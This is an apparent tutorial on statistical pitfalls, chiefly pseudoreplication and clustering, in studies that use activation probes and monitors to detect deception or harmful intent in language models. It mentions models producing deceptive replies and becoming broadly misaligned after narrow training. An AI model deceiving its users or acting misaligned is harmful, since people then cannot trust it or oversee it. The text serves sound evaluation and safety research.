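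A study can miss a real effect if its error bars are too wide. Aarts and colleagues simulated experiments with ten clusters, an ICC of 0.5 and a small true effect of 0.2 standard deviations. An ordinary t-test on the individual observations had about 25% less power (the chance of detecting the effect) than a model that took the clusters into account.

This advantage disappears quickly if the effect varies. In the running example with an ICC of 0.1, the naive standard error becomes too narrow once the standard deviation of the effect, ω, exceeds about 0.04σ. When ω is 0.2σ, a nominal 5% test would reject a true null hypothesis about 29% of the time. Lies about gearboxes and lies in job references are unlikely to move a probe score by exactly the same amount, so it is safer to assume some variation.

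In simulations by Aarts and colleagues, where the effect was zero on average but varied between clusters, ignoring that variation also produced false positives in about 20% to 50% of cases, depending on how much the effect varied and how many observations each cluster had. Accounting for the offsets alone did not help. With an ICC of 0.5, a model that included the offsets but assumed a constant effect had a false positive rate of about 50%, compared with 35% for the ordinary t-test. The model correctly removed the offsets from its error estimate, which made the estimate smaller, but it left out the variation in the effect between clusters.

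The cancellation is also less complete than the formula suggests if the deceptive and honest tokens come from two separate replies to one prompt. Each reply has its own wording and direction, so the difference between the two replies' offsets remains after subtraction and adds to ω². Even within one reply, deceptive tokens usually come in runs, so the slowly varying part doesn't cancel completely.

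### Thresholds set from clustered scores

The effective sample size depends on the quantity that researchers estimate, so one dataset can have several. Noonan studied cutoffs. Suppose the researchers want to flag any token whose probe score exceeds a cutoff that 95% of honest tokens fall below. They estimate the cutoff from their honest scenarios, but a different set of scenarios would give a different cutoff, and the share of all honest tokens below it would vary around 95%. For a target share p and n rows in clusters of equal size, the variance of that share in large samples is

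p(1 − p)/n × [1 + (m − 1)ρ_I]

This is the usual design effect with a different correlation, ρ_I. It measures how strongly two tokens from the same scenario tend to fall on the same side of the cutoff, regardless of their exact scores.

The two correlations can differ greatly. For example, suppose pairs of scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the second score equals the first in half of the pairs and 1 minus the first in the other half. The scores are uncorrelated, so clustering doesn't affect the variance of their mean. For a cutoff at the 90th percentile, however, ρ_I is 4/9 and the variance is 44% larger than for independent scores. Noonan found a smaller difference in SQuAD 2.0, a set of reading-comprehension questions. Within paragraphs, a question-answering model's scores had an ICC of −0.003, but the ICC for whether a score fell below the 90th percentile was 0.064.

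The main measurement uses CoNLL-2003, a standard dataset for teaching software to find names in text. It has 14,041 training sentences in 946 documents, and Noonan gave each sentence a score from a small language model. He then repeatedly drew about 1,000 sentences, set a cutoff, and checked what share of all 14,041 sentences fell below it. In one version he drew sentences independently, and in the other he drew whole documents. Over 4,000 repetitions, independent sentences had an effective sample size of about 1,000, as they should. Whole documents gave these results:

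| Cutoff (percentile) | Correlation within documents (ρ_I) | Effective rows out of about 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 50th | 0.135 | 217 |
| 80th | 0.083 | 326 |
| 90th | 0.037 | 485 |
| 95th | 0.027 | 621 |

The same number of rows therefore gave an effective sample size almost three times as large at the 95th percentile as at the median. Knowing which document a sentence comes from seems to help a good deal in predicting whether its score is above average, but little in predicting whether it is among the most extreme 5%. The same pattern occurs in a model with normally distributed scores, but it doesn't always hold. Extreme cutoffs are still hard to set, even with a larger effective sample size, because few rows lie beyond them.

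The formula predicted all four effective sample sizes to within 8% when the correlation was estimated from the number of sentences below the cutoff in each document. The more common estimate, based on variance between and within documents, would have understated the effective sample size by 23% at the 90th percentile and 31% at the 95th. The two methods weight large and small documents differently, so the choice between them can matter when clusters vary widely in size.

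The formula was less accurate on another dataset, with 25,028 rows from 500 questions. It predicted that clustering would widen the spread of the share below the cutoff by a factor of 5.55, but the measured factor was 4.46. The formula assumes that a question's number of rows is unrelated to its scores, but questions with more rows tended to have lower scores. The same problem could arise in the running example if the model wrote longer replies when it had more to hide.

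An effective sample size also accounts only for the effect of correlation on variance. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cautions that using it in a formula for independent yes-or-no outcomes gives an approximation, because correlated outcomes have a different distribution even when the variance matches.

### Sixty-four subsamples of the same prompts

Researchers can also create correlated data points after recording the activations. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues, 2026) further trained four models on helpful, harmless or mixed conversations. At several stages of training, the study recorded the activation at the last token of each of 250 prompts and treated these activations as a cloud of points. Persistent homology describes the shape of the cloud by connecting points at increasing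 distances and recording when clusters merge and loops appear. The study summarised each shape in 41 numbers.

To see how much the summary depended on the choice of prompts, they drew 64 subsamples of 160 prompts from each cloud. Two subsamples share 102 prompts on average. They tested for differences between the training objectives at the end of training, treating the 64 subsamples as independent, and got p-values far below 0.05. They present this as an example of pseudoreplication and base their conclusions on effect sizes computed from one averaged summary per cloud.

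The design effect shows how little the 64 subsamples add. For a simple mean, two random subsamples of 160 out of 250 prompts have a correlation of 160/250 = 0.64. Any number of them therefore carries less information than 1/0.64, or about 1.6, independent subsamples, which is the ratio of 250 prompts to 160. This is only a rough guide, because the 41-number summary is not a mean. The researchers also chose the number 64, and drawing more subsamples would have lowered the p-values further without adding any new prompts.

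Malhotra and colleagues also repeated the training three times per objective for three of the models and used each training run as one data point. The p-values were then 0.92, 0.93 and 0.998. However, the repeated runs cover only the early stage of training, while the p-values from the inflated test come from the end. The objectives may really have diverged later, so comparing the two tests doesn't show how much of the apparent difference was due to counting subsamples as data points.

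*Minimal Superior Penalties* (2026), a study of how to train and score classifiers, compares two settings using 90 pairs of results, many of which are two readings of the same trained model. The difference between the settings is statistically significant when all 90 pairs are treated as independent, but not when related results are combined, although the average difference is the same. The study estimates that 90 is about ten times the effective sample size.

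### Surveys, ecology and neuroscience

The statistician Leslie Kish introduced the term "design effect" in his 1965 book *Survey Sampling*. Surveys often select people in groups, such as households, because it is cheaper, and Kish's formula gives the resulting loss of precision. The ecologist Stuart Hurlbert coined the term "pseudoreplication" in 1984 for experiments that test a treatment without repeating it independently, or whose repeated measurements are not independent.

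*The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* (Lazic, 2010) illustrates the mistake with ten measurements on each of two rats, drawn from a population with a true mean of 50. If all 20 measurements are treated as independent, testing whether the population mean is 50 gives a p-value of 0.00000027, and researchers would wrongly conclude that the mean is lower. Using one average per rat gives a p-value of 0.287. Treating 250 tokens from each of 40 scenarios as 10,000 independent measurements is a less extreme form of the same mistake.

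The mistake is common in neuroscience, where researchers often record many cells from a few animals. Lazic examined one issue of *Nature Neuroscience* and found pseudoreplication in 12% of the papers. Another 36% were suspect but too vague to judge. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* surveyed studies that treated pregnant animals and measured the effects in their offspring. Only 22% had genuine replication, 46% had pseudoreplication, and 32% gave too little information to tell.

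A later analysis by Constantinos Eleftheriou, Peter Kind and colleagues covered 645 mouse studies of neurological disorders. The Transmitter's *Sounding the alarm on pseudoreplication* reports that more than half had at least one figure affected by pseudoreplication. Suspected cases became more frequent after journals tightened their reporting rules. Kind attributes the increase to better reporting, which made the mistake easier to spot. Eleftheriou says pseudoreplication doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's results.

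## Choosing what to count and what to average

The unit of inference is whatever counts as one independent observation. Neuroscientists who study mice usually choose the mouse, because they want to draw conclusions about mice they haven't examined. Activation studies can aim at several kinds of conclusion, and the unit depends on which one the researchers want to draw. Researchers also have to decide how much weight each text gets in an average, and how to turn hundreds of token scores into one score per text. Both decisions can change a result even if the error bars are correct.

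### The claim determines the unit

Suppose the researchers had built their 40 scenarios by filling each of four templates with ten products and names. They compute the mean probe score over all 10,000 rows and want a standard error for it. The scores have a total variance of 1, of which 0.05 comes from differences between templates, 0.05 from differences between scenarios with the same template, and 0.9 from differences between tokens of the same scenario. The standard error depends on what else the mean is supposed to describe:

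| The mean should also hold for | Variance of the mean | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| other tokens of the same 40 texts | 0.9/10,000 | 0.009 |
| new scenarios from the same four templates | 0.05/40 + 0.9/10,000 | 0.037 |
| new templates | 0.05/4 + 0.05/40 + 0.9/10,000 | 0.118 |
| other language models | all of the above plus the variance between models | no estimate from one model |

Treating all 10,000 rows as independent gives a standard error of 0.010, almost the same as the standard error for a claim about other tokens of the same texts. This naive standard error would therefore suit a study in which the replies ran to thousands of tokens and the researchers saved a random 250 from each. It is far too small for a claim about new scenarios, the kind most deception researchers want to make.

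To support claims about other models, researchers need to test more models, not just more prompts. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared directions that detect a concept (probing directions) with directions that change a model's output when added to an activation (steering directions). In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best steering directions were at least as close to the difference between the class means as the best probing directions were. The 60 combinations cover two concepts and ten layers in each of three models, and neighbouring layers hold similar activations, so the results are not independent. They are good evidence about those three models, but the sample size for a claim about language models in general is three.

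### Sampling and label assignment

Economists face the same decision when they study people who live in the same state. *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?* (Abadie, Athey and colleagues, 2022) recommends clustering standard errors if either sampling or treatment assignment was clustered. Sampling is clustered if researchers select only some of the clusters and then observe units within them. Assignment is clustered if members of a cluster tend to receive the same treatment. In an activation study, the label takes the place of the treatment.

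The running example meets both conditions. The researchers wrote 40 of the many possible scenarios and saved every reply token from each. All tokens from a scenario also have the same label. Either condition alone would make the scenario the cluster.

Correlation between tokens is not enough reason to cluster standard errors. If researchers drew 10,000 tokens at random from millions of conversations to estimate the mean score, few would share a conversation, and the ordinary standard error would be correct. It would also be correct for a random sample of people, even if people from the same state resemble each other. Abadie and colleagues point out that researchers can't tell from the data whether the sampling was clustered, because the data don't include the clusters that nobody selected, so researchers have to know how they chose their scenarios.

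In an earlier version of the paper, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) dispute the common advice to use the largest feasible clusters as a precaution. Clusters that are too coarse can make error bars much too wide. In one simulation from the 2022 version, based on census data for 2.6 million people, the sample included people from every state, each person's treatment was assigned at random, and the treatment's effect varied between states. The clustered standard error averaged 29 times the true standard error, while the ordinary one was within 3% of it. The clustered formula allows for a new sample containing different states, but here the sample already included every state.

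Likewise, in the example with four templates, clustering by template gives a standard error of about 0.118. This is too large if the claim concerns new scenarios from those templates, for which 0.037 would be correct. If the claim concerns new templates, 0.118 is correct, and the researchers need more templates to reduce it.

In another simulation, people from the same state were more likely to receive the same treatment, but every state contained both treated and untreated people. The ordinary standard error was less than a third of the true one, and the clustered standard error was more than seven times too large. A corrected formula by Abadie and colleagues came within 7% of the true value. The correction estimates a separate effect for each cluster, so it requires treated and untreated members in the same cluster. It can't be used in the running example, where each scenario has only one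 label.

### Claims about a fixed set of prompts

Some claims need no sampling error over prompts at all. If a benchmark consists of 40 scenarios and researchers report a model's mean score on that benchmark, there are no other scenarios for the mean to miss. Survey statisticians express this with a correction for finite populations. If researchers observe J scenarios out of a population of N, and the scenario means have a standard deviation of s, then

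standard error = s/√J × √(1 − J/N)

The earlier variance of 0.1036 between scenario means gives a standard deviation, s, of 0.32. The standard error of a mean over 40 scenarios is 0.051 if the population is unlimited, 0.023 if it contains 50 scenarios, and zero if it contains only these 40. Abadie and colleagues apply the same idea to treatment effects. Their corrected variance falls from the usual clustered value towards a smaller one as the sample includes a larger share of the population's clusters.

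This is a reasonable way to analyse some studies. For example, a company may want to know whether an update changed its model's behaviour on the 40 prompts it uses for every release. An error bar that allows for other prompts could hide a real change on these 40.

Other sources of randomness may remain. If the model samples its replies, a second run produces different tokens, so the researchers need several replies per scenario to see how much the mean changes. If they record activations on fixed texts, the mean is exact apart from rounding.

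A comparison between labels can be uncertain even when the prompts are fixed. Suppose researchers take 40 scenarios and randomly choose 20 in which to instruct the model to deceive. A different draw would have put other scenarios in the deceptive group, so the difference between the groups is uncertain even if the researchers draw conclusions only about these 40. The scenario is still the unit of analysis because the researchers assigned the instruction by scenario. If they instead wrote 20 deceptive and 20 honest scenarios on different subjects, they could describe the difference in scores exactly, but they couldn't separate the effect of deception from the effect of the subjects.

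Fixed prompts need no error bar when the claim is only about those prompts. Researchers who compute their uncertainty for 40 fixed texts and then conclude that a probe detects deception are also making a claim about other texts, which their error bar does not cover.

### How the persona study defines its units

Nadaf explicitly fixed the unit of inference in a study of models that become broadly misaligned after training on narrow bad advice, such as reckless medical tips. Nadaf recorded how the original model's activations differ when the same text is attributed to a reckless speaker and to a cautious one. These differences define a small set of directions, called a persona subspace. Removing this subspace from the activations throughout training on the bad advice reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%.

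Counting each prompt once, together with its paraphrases and generations, suits claims about how the model answers new prompts. It makes the samples much smaller than the number of rows. The last two columns of the table are calculated for clusters of equal size and show by what factor a naive standard error would be too small:

| Measurement | Rows | Clusters | Factor if ICC = 1 | Factor if ICC = 0.1 |
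|---|---|---|---|---|
| First training step | 195 prompt identifiers | 75 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Number of training domains | 670 generations | 52 | 3.6 | 1.5 |
| Interventions | 2,100 generations | 83 | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| Free answers to the standard questions | 5,200 generations | 8 | 25.5 | 8.1 |

Nadaf writes that counting rows shrinks the standard error by roughly the square root of the replication factor, the number of rows per cluster. This holds only when the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 1. Otherwise the factor is the square root of the design effect, which is smaller. Nadaf also states that counting the 5,200 generations as independent would inflate the effective sample size by more than two orders of magnitude, which requires an ICC above about 0.15. Clustering by prompt is valid at any ICC, so the choice of unit doesn't depend on its value.

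In one comparison, whether two models clearly differ depends on the unit counted. A model trained on bad data from two domains gave misaligned answers 41.0% of the time, compared with 26.9% for a model trained on four domains. Nadaf counted 52 prompts for each model, which gave overlapping intervals of 28.7% to 54.6% and 16.7% to 40.2%. Counting 670 generations per model as independent would give intervals of about 37% to 45% and 24% to 30%. These don't overlap, so the result would seem to contradict Nadaf's conclusion that spreading bad data over more domains increases misalignment. Counting only prompts is somewhat too cautious, because repeated generations usually add some information, but Nadaf had saved only the overall rates.

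The study departs from its own rule in one place, when it tests whether edits to the trained weights can remove the misalignment. These tests treat all 195 prompt identifiers as separate units, although they belong to 75 prompts. One test seemed to show that an effect was smaller than 0.4 standard deviations, because the design could detect effects down to 0.335. With 75 units, the smallest detectable effect could be as large as 0.54. Nadaf acknowledges the problem and keeps only the weaker conclusion that the test found no effect.

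Results in the study can also vary between training runs, and resampling the prompts doesn't measure that variation. For comparisons between separately trained models, Nadaf adds the variance between training runs, estimated from the models that were trained more than once. The intervals then cover new prompts and new training runs, but still only one base model.

### Token-weighted and scenario-weighted means

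Texts of different lengths raise a question that no error bar can settle. Suppose one text has 900 tokens with a mean score of 0.8, and another has 100 tokens with a mean score of 0.2. Averaging over all tokens gives

(900 × 0.8 + 100 × 0.2)/1,000 = 0.74

while averaging the two text means gives (0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.50. The token-weighted mean is the expected score of a randomly chosen token, and the scenario-weighted mean is the expected score of a randomly chosen text. A study of how often or how strongly a model shows deception across situations usually needs the scenario-weighted mean, because a situation doesn't matter nine times as much when the reply is nine times as long. The token-weighted mean is useful for questions about volume, such as what share of all generated text a filter would mark.

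When scores are unrelated to length, the most precise average gives a text of m tokens a weight proportional to 1/[ρ + (1 − ρ)/m], where ρ is the ICC. At an ICC of 0.1, the text with 900 tokens should get 52% of the weight and the one with 100 tokens 48%, because the extra 800 tokens add almost no precision. Researchers sometimes prefer the token-weighted mean because it seems to use the data more fully, but it gives the longer text 90% of the weight.

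If scores depend on length, the two means estimate different quantities. Before seeing the results, researchers should choose the one that fits their claim. The gap between the means was small in Nadaf's contrast, but it can be large if the deceptive replies are also the long ones.

Length affects training in the same way. Training a probe to minimise its average error over rows gives a 900-token text nine times the influence of a 100-token text. Dividing each row's weight by the length of its text gives both texts equal influence. The imbalance is greater in an AUROC over all rows, because the number of comparisons between a deceptive text and an honest one is the product of their lengths. A pair of 900-token texts contributes 810,000 comparisons, while a pair of 100-token texts contributes 10,000.

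### Pooled and within-scenario AUROC

When a text contains both labels, researchers can compute the AUROC over all tokens together or separately within each scenario. In the earlier example, each of the 40 replies contains 125 deceptive and 125 honest tokens. A pooled AUROC compares every deceptive token with every honest one, and 39 out of 40 of these comparisons are between tokens from different scenarios. A within-scenario AUROC compares only tokens from the same reply, and researchers then average the 40 values.

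The difference between the two can be considerable. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and deceptive tokens score 0.5 higher than honest tokens of the same scenario. If the other differences between the compared tokens come from scores with variance v, then

AUROC = Φ(0.5/√(2v))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With a variance of 0.1 within scenarios and 0.9 between them, v is 0.1 for tokens of the same scenario and 1 for tokens of different scenarios. The within-scenario AUROC is 0.87, and the pooled AUROC is only about 0.64. The probe is good at finding the deceptive part of a given reply, but a single cutoff for all replies would work badly.

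A probe can also do well on the pooled measure without being able to find deceptive passages within a scenario. Suppose 90% of the tokens are deceptive in half the scenarios and 10% in the other half, and a probe gives every token a score of 1 in the first group and 0 in the second. All scores within a scenario are tied, so the AUROC there is 0.5. The pooled AUROC is 0.90, because most deceptive tokens come from the scenarios with the higher score.

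A pooled AUROC suits a monitor that will apply one cutoff to tokens from many conversations. A within-scenario AUROC is better for a tool that highlights suspicious passages in a reply someone has already decided to read. However, the within-scenario AUROC leaves out scenarios whose tokens all have the same label, and the remaining scenarios may be unusual.

In the original running example, every scenario has one label, so the within-scenario AUROC is undefined. The natural measure is an AUROC over scenarios, with one score per scenario, so that every scenario counts equally. To compute it, the researchers must reduce the 250 scores in each reply to one.

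### Reducing a text to one score

The simplest method is to average the token scores. For a linear probe, this gives the same result as averaging the activations first and then scoring them, because averaging and taking a weighted sum can be done in either order. The mean suits a property that is present throughout a text, while the maximum is better for something that may happen in a single sentence. The score at the last token can work well if the model has gathered the relevant information there. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* and later work also use attention probes, which learn how much weight to give each token. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) trains such a probe three times and averages the scores.

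The choice of which tokens to use and how to combine them can change a study's conclusion. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) tested a probe for violations of written rules in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. Its AUROC was 0.952 at the last token, 0.932 for the mean over the response, 0.885 for the maximum, and 0.853 for the mean over all tokens, including the prompt. The best classifier that only counts words reached 0.896 on the same benchmark, so the probe beats it only with the last token or the response mean. Sadeghi and Becker also found that the last token worked better than the maximum, by up to 0.10, for both truthfulness and sentiment in all three of their models.

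Other features are less sensitive to how token values are combined. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) predicts whether an answer is correct from how widely each attention head spreads its attention. Taking the mean over tokens instead of the maximum changed AUROC by only about 0.02, and taking the minimum gave the lowest AUROC. The best way to combine token values seems to depend on the property being predicted and the features used, so researchers should choose it using training scenarios, not the scenarios used for the final score.

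The maximum score tends to be higher in longer texts, even when the scores are pure noise. Suppose the scores are independent and have the same distribution in every text. If one text has 900 tokens and another has 100, the highest of the 1,000 scores is in the longer text 90% of the time. If all deceptive replies had 900 tokens and all honest ones had 100, a useless probe would reach an AUROC of 0.90. Correlation between tokens reduces this effect but usually doesn't remove it. The mean doesn't inherently favor longer texts, although it can still vary with length if the activations do.

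High scores at a few tokens can also cause monitors to raise false alarms. In *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, He, Sel and colleagues (2026) studied probes that look for requests about chemical and biological weapons. Probes that emphasise the highest-scoring tokens often flagged harmless conversations that contained technical terms. He, Sel and colleagues instead average the scores over each stretch of 16 consecutive tokens, then take the mean of the eight highest averages. During training, they also penalise uneven scores in harmless exchanges. At a false-positive rate of 1%, they report a 35.55% gain in the share of harmful exchanges detected over strong earlier probes that also work during text generation.

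The method is meant to require evidence from several places in a text, but the stretches overlap. Eight that begin at consecutive tokens cover only 23 tokens, so one technical sentence could supply them all. The method probably helps mainly by smoothing out isolated high scores. Its advantage was also smaller on general high-stakes conversations, which averaged about 300 tokens, compared with 3,000 for the weapons data. He and colleagues suggest that shorter texts and less precise labels are responsible, but the datasets differ in both respects, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

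### False alarms per token and per conversation

A monitor usually raises an alarm about a conversation if any token scores above a cutoff. Suppose it wrongly flags 0.1% of honest tokens. If the tokens were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a conversation of 500 tokens would be

1 − 0.999^500 = 0.39

or 39%. If all 500 tokens had the same score, the chance would be 0.1%, because the monitor would flag either all of them or none. Real conversations usually fall somewhere in between. The average number of wrongly flagged tokens per conversation is 0.5 in both cases, but correlation concentrates them in fewer conversations:

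share of conversations with an alarm = (average flagged tokens per conversation) / (average flagged tokens per conversation with an alarm)

If conversations contain 0.5 falsely flagged tokens on average, and those with a false alarm contain ten on average, then 0.5/10, or 5%, of conversations have a false alarm. The rate per token doesn't show how the flagged tokens are distributed across conversations, so researchers have to measure false alarms per conversation. He and colleagues compute the false-positive rate over whole exchanges, although their probe produces a new score at every token.

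The false-alarm rate per conversation also depends on length. If each token independently has a 0.1% chance of triggering a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 26% over 300 tokens and 95% over 3,000. A rate measured on short conversations would then be a poor estimate for a service whose users write long ones.

To set a cutoff for a chosen false-alarm rate, researchers can take the highest score in each honest conversation and choose a value above, for example, 99% of those scores. This accounts for correlation and length, provided that the conversations resemble those the monitor will be used on. The running example has too few honest scenarios to measure a rate as low as 1% this way. With 20 scenarios, a single false alarm is a rate of 5%, even though the 5,000 honest rows seem to offer much finer resolution.

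### When tokens need their own labels

Most examples so far have used one label for a whole reply. This is sensible when deception runs through all of it, but a poor choice for long factual answers that mix correct names, dates and citations with made-up ones. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) therefore labels each name, date or citation separately. A language model with web search checks whether each one is supported, and every token in that name, date or citation gets the resulting label. A probe can then flag an invented citation while the model is still writing its answer.

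Even a wrong date can contain correct tokens. In "born in 2002", perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. Obeso and colleagues therefore gradually shift the training objective from individual tokens to the highest score within each labelled phrase. Under this objective, at least one token in a fabricated phrase should score high, and every token in a supported phrase should score low. They also use the highest score to evaluate the probe, so a name counts once regardless of how many tokens it has. A linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.87 on long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a method that samples several answers and measures how much their meanings differ.

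The labels contain errors. A human annotator agreed with the automatic labels in 84% of 50 cases. In another test, the researchers inserted 904 factual errors into 100 rewritten Wikipedia passages, and the labelling system found 729 of them, or 80.6%.

With token-level labels, the token or phrase is the right thing to score, but it isn't the unit of inference. Names in one answer share a subject, and a model that knows little about a court case may invent several details about it. For a claim about answers to new questions, each question and everything generated from it therefore form one cluster. Likewise, the 904 inserted errors come from 100 passages, so an error bar for the 80.6% should treat each passage as a cluster.

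## Standard errors and significance tests at the scenario level

Researchers who use the scenario as their cluster can compute an error bar or p-value in several ways. They can average the scores within each scenario and test the averages, correct the standard error for correlation within scenarios, resample whole scenarios, shuffle labels between scenarios, or fit a statistical model in which scenarios are a source of variation. All five methods start from a table with a score, a label and a scenario number in every row. The scores should come from a probe trained on other data.

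### Six scenarios with four tokens each

A cut-down version of the running example is small enough to check by hand. It has three deceptive and three honest scenarios, and each reply has only four tokens:

| Scenario | Label | Probe scores | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | deceptive | 0.9, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 | 0.8 |
| 2 | deceptive | 0.5, 0.7, 0.7, 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 3 | deceptive | 0.3, 0.5, 0.3, 0.5 | 0.4 |
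| 21 | honest | 0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 22 | honest | 0.2, 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 23 | honest | 0.0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.0 | 0.1 |

The deceptive rows average 0.6 and the honest rows 0.3, a difference of 0.3. The naive test treats the 12 rows in each group as independent. The scores in each group have a variance of 0.04, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.04/12 + 0.04/12) = 0.082. The difference is 3.7 standard errors from zero, and a t-test gives a p-value of 0.0013.

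### One number per scenario

The simplest remedy is to reduce each scenario to one number, usually its mean, and run an ordinary test on those numbers. The three scenario means in each group also happen to have a variance of 0.04. The standard error of the difference is then √(0.04/3 + 0.04/3) = 0.163, twice the naive one. The difference is 1.84 standard errors from zero, and with six data points the p-value is 0.14.

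If each scenario had 250 tokens in the same pattern, the naive test would put the difference 30 standard errors from zero, while the test on scenario means would still give 0.14.

If every scenario contains both deceptive and honest tokens, the test should use the difference between their means within each scenario. When a model answers each benchmark question several times, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* likewise recommends averaging the answers to each question first, then computing the standard error from those averages.

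This method requires the scenarios to be independent of each other and, when there are few of them, the means to be roughly normally distributed. It gives every scenario the same weight, which usually reduces precision only slightly, even if the replies differ in length. Researchers can misuse the method by trying the mean, the maximum and the last token, then reporting whichever gives the lowest p-value.

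The error bar for an AUROC computed across scenarios requires a method other than averaging per-scenario values, because AUROC is undefined for a scenario with only one label.

### Clustered standard errors

A clustered standard error leaves the rows as they are and corrects the error bar for their correlation. For the mean of n rows, let r be a row's score minus that mean. Then

clustered standard error = (1/n) × √[sum over scenarios of (sum of r within the scenario)²]

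Deviations within a scenario mostly cancel in the inner sum if their signs are random, but if the whole scenario lies above the average, they add up and the scenario contributes a large square.

Multiplying out the squares gives products of each row with itself, which add up to the naive variance apart from a factor of (n − 1)/n, and products of different rows from the same scenario, which account for their correlation. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the formula in this expanded form and describes it as a sliding scale between counting rows and counting clusters.

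In the deceptive group, the deviations from 0.6 add up to 0.8 in scenario 1, zero in scenario 2 and −0.8 in scenario 3. The standard error of the group mean is √(0.64 + 0 + 0.64)/12 = 0.094. The honest group has the same standard error, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.094² + 0.094²) = 0.133.

This is smaller than the 0.163 from the scenario means. The formula uses deviations from a mean computed from the same three scenarios, so the deviations are too small on average. Multiplying the variance by 3/2 corrects for this and gives 0.163 again. With 20 scenarios per group, the factor is only 20/19.

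The p-value also depends on how researchers treat the small number of clusters. The difference is 2.25 uncorrected standard errors from zero. A normal distribution gives a p-value of 0.024, which looks significant, but a t-distribution with four degrees of freedom (six scenarios minus two group means) gives 0.088.

The formula allows any pattern of correlation within a scenario, including one that fades with distance. It assumes that scenarios are independent, so it fails if they share a template and the claim extends to other templates. It also needs many clusters. Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, recommend clustered standard errors for regression when the number of clusters is large. Cameron and Miller (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, warn that in practice tests often reject true null hypotheses too frequently, sometimes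 even with many clusters.

### The link to regression

The formula is a special case of an estimator that the biostatisticians Kung-Yee Liang and Scott Zeger introduced in 1986. It applies to regression, which predicts a score from one or more variables. Let X be the table of predictors, with one line per row of data, and let X_c and r_c be the predictors and prediction errors for scenario c. The estimated variances and covariances of the regression coefficients are

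(X′X)⁻¹ × [sum over scenarios of X_c′ r_c r_c′ X_c] × (X′X)⁻¹

where the prime (′) swaps the rows and columns of a table. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* derives its formula from a regression whose only predictor is a constant. X is then a column of n ones, X′X is n, and X_c′ r_c is the sum of the deviations in scenario c, so the expression reduces to the square of the clustered standard error above.

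If a column that is 1 for deceptive rows and 0 for honest ones is added, that column's coefficient is the difference between the groups. In the six-scenario example, it is 0.3 with a standard error of 0.133, as before. Researchers can add more columns for token position or reply length. They can also compare two probes by subtracting one probe's score from the other's in each row and clustering the differences. The scores need a common scale, such as 1 for a correct classification and 0 for an error.

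### From benchmark questions to tokens

Miller calculated clustered and naive standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage of text, while MGSM contains each maths problem in ten languages:

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Naive standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
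| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) recommends clustering standard errors on the unit of randomization, for example the passage when several questions are about the same passage. On DROP, the clustered error bar is three times as wide as the naive one. The paper warns that ignoring such clusters can lead researchers to see a difference between two models where none exists.

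These results concern benchmark scores, but the formula also applies to activations. Its only inputs are a number for each row and a record of which rows belong together. The number can be a probe score instead of a mark for a correct answer, and a cluster can be 250 tokens from one scenario instead of ten translations of one problem. The researchers must have obtained whole clusters at a time, and the clusters must be independent.

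The ratio is probably larger for activations, because their clusters contain more rows. If all clusters in a benchmark had the same size, the ratios in the table would correspond to intraclass correlations of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. With 250 tokens per scenario, even a correlation of 0.09 would make the naive standard error almost five times too small. The clustered formula is also less reliable for activation studies, because they tend to have far fewer clusters than these benchmarks.

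### The cluster bootstrap

The bootstrap replaces the formula for a standard error with repeated resampling of the data. For a cluster bootstrap of the running example, researchers would

1. draw 20 deceptive and 20 honest scenarios at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all;
2. collect every row of each scenario drawn, counting the rows twice if the scenario came up twice;
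3. recompute the statistic on these rows; and
4. repeat this at least 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

For a simple mean, the bootstrap offers little advantage. In the six-scenario example, the bootstrap standard error of the difference is 0.133, the same as the uncorrected clustered standard error, and it is too small for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* describes the bootstrap as unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated.

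The bootstrap is useful for AUROC. Each deceptive row is compared with every honest row, so the comparisons overlap and a simple standard error doesn't apply. With the bootstrap, researchers only have to recompute the AUROC on each resample. With scenario means as scores, eight of the nine pairs in the example are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.89. In the remaining pair, deceptive scenario 3 scores below honest scenario 21. About half of all resamples omit at least one of these two scenarios and therefore have an AUROC of 1. The 95% interval runs from 0.56 to 1.00.

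If no pair were out of order, every resample would have an AUROC of 1 and the interval would have no width, even with only six scenarios. The bootstrap only resamples the existing scenarios, so it can't account for a difficult scenario that the researchers didn't write.

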